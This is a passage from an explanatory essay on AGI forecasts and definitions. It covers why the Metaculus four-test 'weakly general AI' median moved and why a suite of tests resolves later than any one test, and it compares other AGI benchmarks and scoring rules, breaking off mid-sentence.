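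The actual median on 30 October 2025 was 17 October 2027. So the passing of time could explain the whole ten-month slip, and forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic about the underlying question. The calculation is rough, partly because the number of forecasters grew from 1,554 to about 1,700 over this period, and partly because the rules allow a panel to choose a date in the past, so a forecaster doesn't have to rule out every day that has gone by.

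Particular conditions in the question probably kept the date from moving earlier. One trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. Forecasts for the game alone also moved later. In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for when AI could learn it in under 30 minutes was 27 July 2025. By August 2025 the median was 28 February 2026, and by November it was 29 April 2026.

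However, even the latest of those dates was about a year and a half earlier than the median for the whole suite at the time, even though the question about the game set a far stricter limit, 30 minutes rather than 100 hours. If the two groups of forecasters agreed, they must have expected something other than learning speed to delay a pass on the whole suite. The "unified" requirement is a plausible reason, since a specialised program could satisfy the question about the game. But only 62 people had answered that question, so the two groups may just have held different views.

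A comparison with the more demanding Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", also suggests that the four-test question has its own obstacles. The median for the more demanding question moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to 8 November 2030 by 26 October 2026. Over the same twelve months, the median for the four-test question moved only six weeks earlier. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a date two years away can't move two and a half years earlier. Still, forecasters evidently saw a lot of progress but didn't think it brought a pass on all four tests much closer. They may have doubted that anyone would bother to test a modern model on the old game, or that a panel would accept the result.

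Another sign of such doubts is that the share of the forecast falling after 2200 rose from 1.0% around the end of 2024 to 2.3% in August 2025. Few people are likely to have concluded in those months that AI would need another 175 years to pass an SAT, so some may have decided that the question would never formally resolve, but this is also a guess.

Metaculus lets users list "key factors" behind a forecast, but the ones listed for this question were not much help. In October 2025, the factors with the most votes on Anthony's page were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. Serious suggestions, such as delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, got one vote at most.

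### The turn in 2026

The median forecast moved seven months earlier between March and October 2026. It would normally have moved later as time passed, so forecasters must have responded to something. The most obvious explanation is Astra's release and the reported video, since the game was the test that general-purpose models had seemed furthest from passing. The timing fits, but the copies don't show which day the forecast changed or why.

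On 26 October, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast was 23 September 2026, which means a 25% chance that the official date would be that day or earlier, even though it was already more than a month in the past. Some of this probability may come from old forecasts that users never updated. But forecasting a past date also makes sense, because the rules allow the official date to be in the past. If a panel accepts Astra in 2027, the official date could still be in September 2026.

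## Why can a whole suite take longer than each of its tests?

In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected AI to master Montezuma's Revenge about a year and a half before one system passed the four-test suite. Yet the game looked like the hardest of the four tests for general-purpose models. Part of the gap could arise because a suite isn't complete until its last test is. Metaculus also requires one system to pass every test, and someone has to show that it did.

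### Waiting for the last test

Suppose four friends agree to start dinner when everyone has arrived. They travel separately, and each has an even chance of arriving by eight. The chance that all four are there by eight is $(1/2)^4=1/16$, or about 6%, so dinner will very probably start after eight.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that AI passes a given test by date $t$. Suppose that it is the same for all four tests and that the four dates are independent. The probability that AI has passed all four by date $t$ is then $F(t)^4$, and the suite's median is the date at which this reaches one half:

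$$F(t)^4=\tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(t)=2^{-1/4}\approx 0.84$$

The median for a suite of four tests falls at the 84th percentile of the dates for each test. In a normal distribution, that is almost exactly one standard deviation after the median. If the standard deviation is three years, a forecaster who gives every test a median of 2027 should give the suite a median of 2030. The delay would be 1.6 years with two tests and 4.5 years with ten. It shrinks as forecasters become more certain about each date. If the standard deviation is six months, four tests add only six months.

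Friends who share a taxi arrive together, and the dates of the tests may be linked too. A better training method could bring all four forward, and a shortage of chips could hold all four back. A simple model splits each date into a part that all the tests share and a part of its own:

$$T_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared median, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $Z$ is the luck that affects every test, and $E_i$ is the luck that affects only test $i$. All the $Z$ and $E_i$ are independent standard normal variables, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two dates. With $\sigma$ at three years, the model gives these results:

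| Correlation between dates | Chance of all four passes by the shared median | Delay of the suite's median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | 37% | 1.0 year |
| 1 | 50% | none |

If the correlation $\rho$ is 1, the term with $E_i$ disappears, the four dates are identical, and the suite takes no longer than any one test. But the delay is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.9 still leaves about a third of the delay there would be with no correlation.

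Another assumption in the model is that all four tests look equally hard. If one test is clearly the hardest, the others add little delay. Suppose three tests share a median of 2027 and the fourth has a median of 2032, again with independent dates and a standard deviation of three years. The suite's median is then only about five months later than the fourth test's.

Current general-purpose models would very probably pass the Winograd and SAT tests, which leaves at most Montezuma's Revenge and a conversation test with well-informed judges. Waiting for the last of two equally uncertain tests adds about half as much delay as waiting for the last of four, so this effect probably explains less of the remaining delay than it did in 2020.

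### One system has to pass them all

Let $t(s,i)$ be the date on which someone shows that system $s$ passes test $i$, or infinity if nobody ever does. The first system to pass test $i$ does so at $\min_s t(s,i)$. The last of these first passes comes at $\max_i\min_s t(s,i)$, by which point each test has been passed by at least one system, though not necessarily the same one.

A particular system completes the suite on the date of its own last pass, $\max_i t(s,i)$. The first system to complete the suite does so at $\min_s\max_i t(s,i)$. This can't happen before every test has a winner:

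$$\max_i\min_s t(s,i)\;\le\;\min_s\max_i t(s,i)$$

To see why, let $D$ be the date when a single system first completes the suite. That system has passed every test by $D$, so the first pass on each test, by any system, came on or before $D$. This includes the latest of those first passes. If no system ever completes the suite, $D$ is infinite and the inequality still holds.

In symbols, for any system $s$ and any test $i$,

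$$\min_{s'}t(s',i)\;\le\;t(s,i)\;\le\;\max_j t(s,j)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $s$ and the right side doesn't depend on $i$, so the inequality holds for the test that makes the left side largest and the system that makes the right side smallest, which is the result above.

The table works through an invented example, with dates in years from an arbitrary start.

| System | Conversation | Winograd schemas | SAT | Game | All four |
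|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing specialist | never | never | never | 1 | never |
| Early language model | 7 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Later language model | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| First pass by any system | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

By year 7, each of the four tests has been passed by at least one system, but no single system passes all four until year 10. That system is the later language model, which wasn't the first to pass any of the tests. The two dates would be the same if the early language model had passed the game by year 7.

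The answer also depends on what counts as one system. If a panel treats the two language models as versions of a single product, it can use the earlier date in each column. The product then passes the four tests in years 7, 2, 5 and 9, completing the suite in year 9. If the panel also includes the specialist, counting three separate programs behind one menu as one system, the date moves to year 7. It can't be any earlier, because nothing had passed the conversation test before then. The "unified" clause in the Metaculus question in effect determines which rows can be combined, and here it changes the date by up to three years. Ethan Mollick's count of three passes also combined rows.

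A gap between the two dates can arise because a network of fixed size has to divide its capacity among tasks. DeepMind's generalist model Gato, for example, did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on them. A gap can also arise because companies replace their models quickly. Each new model starts with no results, and a company may withdraw an old one before anyone has finished testing it, as happened with GPT-4.5.

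### A pass has to be shown

A system may be able to pass a test long before anyone shows that it can. The date in the table can therefore be split into two parts,

$$t(s,i)=c(s,i)+d(s,i)$$

where $c$ is the date on which the system becomes able to pass and $d$ is the delay before someone demonstrates it. If nobody ever runs the test, $d$ is infinite, however capable the system is.

Developers have little reason to run these tests. A company launching a model wants results that set it apart from its rivals, and a high score on pronoun puzzles from 2019 doesn't do that. The conversation test is also inconvenient to organise because it needs judges and human witnesses as well as a model.

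In the discussion of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader asked the market's creator how it would settle if nobody tried the Loebner-style test and experts disagreed about whether a system would pass. The creator replied that he would settle it as "yes" if he thought the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He added that he basically expected weak AGI to exist by then but was betting against it because he doubted the experts would recognise it.

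Traders in the same discussion read the conditions differently. One said that AI had met every requirement except the conversation test, which he considered trivial, and unification, which he considered somewhat subjective. Another replied that nothing had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard. If a panel had an 80% chance of accepting each of four passes, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 41% chance of accepting all four. The true figure would probably be higher, because panel members who read one condition leniently are likely to read the others leniently too.

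Training a model to be a good product can also delay a pass on the conversation test, because refusals and other assistant habits show the judge that it is an AI. A newer assistant could even do worse on that test than its predecessor while improving at everything its customers care about.

Metaculus can remove some of this delay by backdating a pass to the system's first public report, but only if the system is still available to test or its developer makes a credible claim about it.

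### How often must a system pass?

A system that passes each test 90% of the time sounds reliable. But if its results on the four tests are independent, it passes all four in one sitting only

$$0.9^4\approx 66\%$$

of the time. To pass all four in 90% of sittings, it would need a rate of about 97.4% on each. Independence matters here too. If one fault, such as misreading images, causes every failure at once, the system passes all four in 90% of sittings. If the failures never fall in the same sitting, it passes all four in only 60%.

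How much this delays the suite depends on the rules about retries. A system with a 66% chance of passing all four tests in one sitting has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in two sittings and a 96% chance in three. A developer that can retry and publish the best result would face little delay. The Metaculus criteria don't require all four passes in one sitting, and the word "reliably" applies only to the conversation test.

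A panel that wanted reliability on every test would need many more runs. Showing at the usual statistical standard that a system's true pass rate is above 90% takes about 29 passes in a row, because a system with a rate of exactly 90% would still manage that about 5% of the time. That many runs would be easy for an SAT paper but harder for the game. GPT-6 Astra's single run through Portal took about 24 hours and would have cost $571, so 29 runs would cost about $16,600. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would be a lot of money for an enthusiast.

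### When tests fall together

The opposing argument is that these delays matter much less for general-purpose models than for the programs people had in mind in 2020. The training that enables a language model to play Montezuma's Revenge has usually also taught it mathematics, conversation and everyday facts, whereas a program that masters the game by trial and error learns nothing about algebra. By the time the language model passes the hardest test, it has probably passed the easier ones, or would if someone ran them. The date it completes the suite is then the date it passes the hardest test, and the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal.

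Results on the other three tests support this. The language models GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each did well on one of them without special training for it.

The change in the Metaculus forecast also fits this view. On 20 June 2026 the median was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. By 26 October, after Astra's release and the reported video of it playing the game, the median had moved almost ten months earlier, to September 2027. If forecasters had expected a long wait for the suite even after a general-purpose model could play the game, the video should have affected the median much less. They may have been reacting to Astra's other results, though. They still expected to wait about a year after the video, so they apparently hadn't dismissed the delays entirely.

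The optimistic view is weakest for the conversation test, because training models as assistants may make them worse at imitating people. If so, progress on the game is little help in predicting when a system will pass the conversation test with well-informed judges.

Researchers could settle much of this by filling in the table with real results. Some developers publish their models' weights, so old models remain available after newer ones replace them. Researchers could run all four tests on a leading public model from each year since 2020, using the same harness and judges. Because every model would take every test, the results would show what each could do, without the delay before someone tests a model and reports the result.

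If general ability drives all four results, each model family should cross the four thresholds within a release or two, and in a similar order. If winning the game and passing as human require conflicting traits, some models should improve on one and get worse on the other. A model from 2025 might also already meet every condition but not have been tested on all of them. Running the conversation test on both the ordinary assistant and a version trained to imitate a person would help measure how much product training lowers the score.

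### Judging several conditions at once

Forecasters may not allow enough for any of these delays. In 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported an experiment in which people chose between two bets. They could win the first by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, and the second by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was $0.9^7\approx 48\%$, compared with 50% for the single draw.

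A loss of two percentage points is trivial, but the choice suggests how people estimate the odds. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people start from the probability of a single step, here 90%, and don't reduce it enough for the number of steps. They thought this helps explain why projects finish late, since a project usually needs many steps to go right.

A forecaster who thinks AI will probably pass each of four tests by 2027 could make the same mistake and give the suite nearly the same date. However, the tests probably aren't independent, as draws from a bag are, so the correct reduction in probability is smaller than for marbles. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake and multiply the four probabilities as if the tests were unrelated. If each test has a 90% chance, this gives the suite a 66% chance, which may be too low.

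### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The best evidence of how wording affects such forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not when businesses would adopt it.

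An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The researchers' combined forecasts were decades apart in the opposite direction:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
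| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put an even chance of full automation 122 years away. That forecast came from only 97 of the survey's 352 respondents, those who answered the question about occupations. The newest figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that ran in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. The researchers who ran it still can't fully explain the gap, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

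Grace and colleagues suggest that the questions before each forecast may have affected the answers. The occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a date for it. They had therefore been thinking about the hardest case before they forecast the automation of all occupations. The most common answers for the last occupation were computer and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own work.

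Researchers who forecast individual tasks instead were each given four from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance within ten years. Anyone who judged "every task" by these examples would have been thinking of fairly easy tasks. This may explain why the combined forecasts put surgeons and AI researchers later than "every task", even though both jobs consist of tasks.

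The changes between 2022 and 2023 offer some support for this explanation. Grace's team compared average answers, leaving out extreme ones, from respondents who gave the number of years until each event had a 50% chance. The expected wait for the last occupation, the hardest part of the set, fell by 32 years, and the wait for all occupations fell by a similar amount, 38 years. The wait for all tasks fell by 12 years, though the wait for no listed task changed by much more than six. However, the list doesn't include every task, and respondents may have changed their minds about harder ones.

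Another difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, someone who expected a war or a collapse might give a later date, but respondents would have to expect decades of disruption to produce a gap this size. A simpler possibility is that some respondents forecast adoption despite the instructions, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task".

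Later dates such as 2116 are less reliable because they depend partly on the shape of the curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. Half of the respondents in each group gave probabilities for fixed future years, and the furthest year for occupations was only 50 years away. At a 10% chance, the 2023 forecasts were only ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

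Even the way the question was asked had a large effect on the forecast dates. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as different ways of asking about the same event. It pools the 2023 answers, fits more flexible curves and takes the median forecast instead of the average. This gives a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. With the older method, the answers about occupations gave an 80% chance by 2843. The pooled date is a reasonable compromise if the two questions are equally good, but the calculation can't show whether they are.

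This problem should affect the four-test suite less, because each test has a name and a threshold, so nobody has to imagine "every task". But some forecasters may give a date for the Metaculus question's title, "weakly general AI", instead of its four criteria. An experiment could check this with three groups. The first would see only the title, and the second would see the full criteria. The third would give a date for each test, name the one likely to come last, and then forecast the suite. If the third group gave much later dates than the second, forecasters probably hadn't allowed enough time for the last test.

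## How do other lists of milestones define general AI?

A system must pass all four tests to pass the suite. Some other lists require only a certain number of passes, such as eight out of ten, and some average the results. Another option is to drop the pass mark and place every system on one scale. The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tests, because a system that is very strong in some areas and very weak in others does well under one rule and badly under another.

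### Every test, but harder ones

On 23 August 2020, seven months after the question about weakly general AI, Metaculus opened a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It also requires a single unified system to pass four tests. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves the wording as of February 2026:

- **Conversation.** The system passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio as well as text. The organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants.
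- **Model car.** Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, the system assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- **Knowledge.** It averages at least 90% on a large collection of questions from many fields, which Dan Hendrycks and others compiled.
- **Programming.** It solves programming problems under "top-1 strict accuracy", which means that only its first program for each problem counts and that the program has to pass every check.

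The knowledge test averages scores across subjects, so a system can make up for poor answers in law with good ones in biology, but it can't make up for a badly built car with high scores on other tests.

The human baseline also differs. The tests for weakly general AI were supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, whereas these four tests only have to be "completable by at least some humans". Very few people could pass all four. But one successful demonstration is enough for the conversation and car tests, although the wording also includes "reliably".

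In February 2025 the community median was 4 April 2030. A year later it was April 2033, and by 26 October 2026 it had moved back to 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The October 2026 median is 38 months later than the median for the weaker question. The model car task probably explains some of the gap, since none of the weaker question's four tests requires a robot.

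The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise in 2022, used a very similar definition. Its participants estimated when one unified system would meet all the criteria. They included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions.

Even this list may be too easy. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model could pass without being able to develop new abilities for itself. In April 2026 the market price implied a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak. But few people had traded on it, and the creator will settle it by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

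### Eight out of ten

On 30 December 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They grouped the tasks by how good a person would have to be:

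- **Ordinary adults (four tasks).** Follow a new film and know when to laugh. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text. Write accurate short biographies and obituaries. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Experts (two tasks).** Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
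- **The most proficient people (four tasks).** Write Pulitzer-calibre books. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage needs eight tasks, and the first two groups contain only six, so at least two must come from the hardest group. The proofs look like the best prospect. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's setup, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries, though the AI has to convert all 20 papers. If it manages that and everything in the first two groups, it still needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader commented that these three are closer to superintelligence than to AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

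Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses, and Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he does. At those stakes, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity.

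The bet was apparently still open in October 2026, with 14 months to go. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 makes the video-game task look more achievable than it did when they made the bet. The three prize-level tasks are harder to assess because they depend on the judges' taste or on what scientists come to think of a discovery.

Marcus and Brundage's bet handles two of the four-test suite's problems better than the Metaculus question does. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring is allowed within reasonable limits, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges can also decide that a task is feasible even if nobody has attempted it, so Brundage wouldn't lose merely because a task had no commercial value.

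### Averaging ten abilities

The best-known average comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is a co-author.

They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tend to rise and fall together. Vocabulary and general knowledge scores do, for instance, so the theory groups them under one broad ability. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

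Hendrycks and colleagues use ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
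| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, the areas closest to the SAT and the Winograd schemas. It got no points for long-term memory storage, such as remembering the name of someone it met the day before. It also lost all four points for hallucination because it made up facts too often. The four-test suite covers neither weakness well.

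Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra or any other 2026 model. The definition describes tasks and gives examples, rather than setting a fixed benchmark. People have to judge whether a system can do each task, so two graders may reach different totals.

The lists may also differ on what counts as memory. A model that forgets everything between conversations can save notes, or its developer can put months of documents into each prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness without removing it. A prompt long enough to hold a few hours of work is expensive, and the method fails for jobs that take weeks. By contrast, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede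 that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under their approach, a model with good notes could earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed.

The weights are open to argument too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks's team for taking the areas from a theory that predates the dispute, since nobody can drop an area after seeing a system fail in it. But it notes that the team still had to choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

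*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses a version of the theory that treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and given the nine resulting areas equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

Hendrycks's team made a bigger choice when they left out abilities such as touch, smell and movement. The same version of the theory includes these abilities, but the team wanted to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half of the total score, so a system without those abilities can score at most 50%.

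### When a high average isn't enough

Suppose the pass mark is 70% in each of ten areas. One system scores 100% in nine areas and 10% in long-term memory storage, and another scores 80% in all ten.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91% | 80% |
| Pass at least eight areas | passes | passes |
| Pass every area | fails | passes |
| Lowest area | 10% | 80% |

The uneven system has the higher average but fails the every-test rule. Which one is closer to general intelligence depends on the job. The uneven system would be better at answering a hard question in one sitting, but the even one would make a better colleague because it would remember what you told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example of a system with a 90% score and no memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile along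 with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average itself is the mistake, because it lets strength in one area cancel out failure in another. He uses a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ it is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. At $p=0$ (taken as a limit) it is the geometric mean, and at $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score matters, which is another form of the every-test rule. In these four cases, the uneven system gets 91%, 79%, 53% and 10%, while the even system always gets 80%.

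Fourati reports that GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average (one percentage point more than in the table above), 16% on the geometric mean and zero on the harmonic mean. On his own measure, which averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

GPT-5's 16% should be treated with some caution because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times larger would raise the 16% to about 20%. His combined measure also penalizes a single gap heavily. A system with perfect scores in nine areas and zero in memory storage would get only about 38%.

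Fourati supports the 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the two measures need not give similar percentages. The scores are also unlikely to have stayed close. By 26 October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, and a system without memory storage could not score near that on Fourati's measure.

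A stronger argument for Fourati's side is that abilities depend on each other. Someone who can't retain anything new will struggle to learn a trade, however well they reason. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea twice. It scores a system in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, by its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system reaches a level only if its score in every family clears the threshold.

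But requiring a pass on every test can give absurd results for people. A deaf professor would fail auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The rule is also a poor way to track progress, as Fourati acknowledges, because the lowest score doesn't rise until the weakest area improves. A system could learn mathematics, vision and speech in the meantime without its score changing.

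Hendrycks and colleagues use an average score, but their definition is close to the rule that a system must pass every test. They say that a score of 100% signifies AGI, and a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every area. Lower averages show how far a system has progressed toward that.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, has no pass mark. It deals with a practical problem, which is that old models took old benchmarks and new models take new ones, so their scores can't be compared directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, both on the same scale, and assume that

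$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low if a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones.

An invented example shows how the method links models that never took the same test. Let every slope be 1.

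1. An old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark. Since $\sigma(1)\approx 73\%$, the model is one unit above that benchmark.
2. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. It is therefore two units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart.
3. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and three above the easy one.

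The new model is therefore two units more capable than the old one. No set of values fits real data perfectly, so a computer finds values that make the total error small. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60, which predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%, compared with its reported score of 87.5%. GPT-5's capability was 2.65. For the published index, Epoch rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Those two numbers are a convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, and the scores aren't percentages.

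The order of the models seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the method to a separate collection of results and compared the resulting ranking of 74 models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the same order.

However, a model's place on the scale is little guide to how uneven its abilities are. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities and chose one for simplicity. Several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. So a Claude model and a Gemini model could have the same index but be good at different things.

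The index also depends on what people have chosen to measure. *Frontier Lag* lists five groups of benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model takes a series of actions), knowledge and writing. None is devoted to remembering earlier conversations, so GPT-5 could top Ho's list of notable models while scoring zero for memory storage under Hendrycks's definition.

The index doesn't place people on its scale either. It can show that one model is well ahead of another, or that progress has sped up, but no particular score counts as general AI.

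### Breadth and performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate breadth and performance separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance has one of six levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
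| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

Rating level and generality separately distinguishes systems that a single scale would confuse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at level 4 but narrow. SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd, whose sentence inspired the schemas, is narrow and at level 1. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 of general AI. It could already write short essays at level 2, but a general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to get that rating. They thought level 2 of general AI best matched what people usually mean by AGI, and no public system had reached it.

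Requiring "most" tasks is similar to the eight-out-of-ten rule, except that nobody has listed the tasks. Morris and colleagues say that an unambiguous rating would require a standard set. They considered an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus, which included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They wrote that failing some of these tasks might show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. The same doubt applies to the four-test suite.

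According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to classifying systems as only "narrow" or "general" and proposed five degrees of breadth, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" column between the two. A middle category seems necessary for a system like Gato, which could do hundreds of control tasks but few of them as well as a specialist.

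Burnell's team, which includes some of the same researchers, has since dropped the single rating. They propose testing ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and reporting what percentage of people a system beats in each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tests would be private, and outsiders would check the results.

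They say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This understates how demanding the standard is, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores, only about one person in 11 would qualify.

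Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any real system yet. They think existing benchmarks aren't good enough, partly because many are public and partly because there are large gaps in areas such as attention and learning.

### Short tests and long jobs

Most of these lists consist of tasks that a person could finish in an afternoon. But much paid work takes weeks, and the worker has to keep track of what has changed, notice mistakes and decide what to do next. Critics doubt that any collection of short tests can show whether a system can do such work.

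Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job properly in

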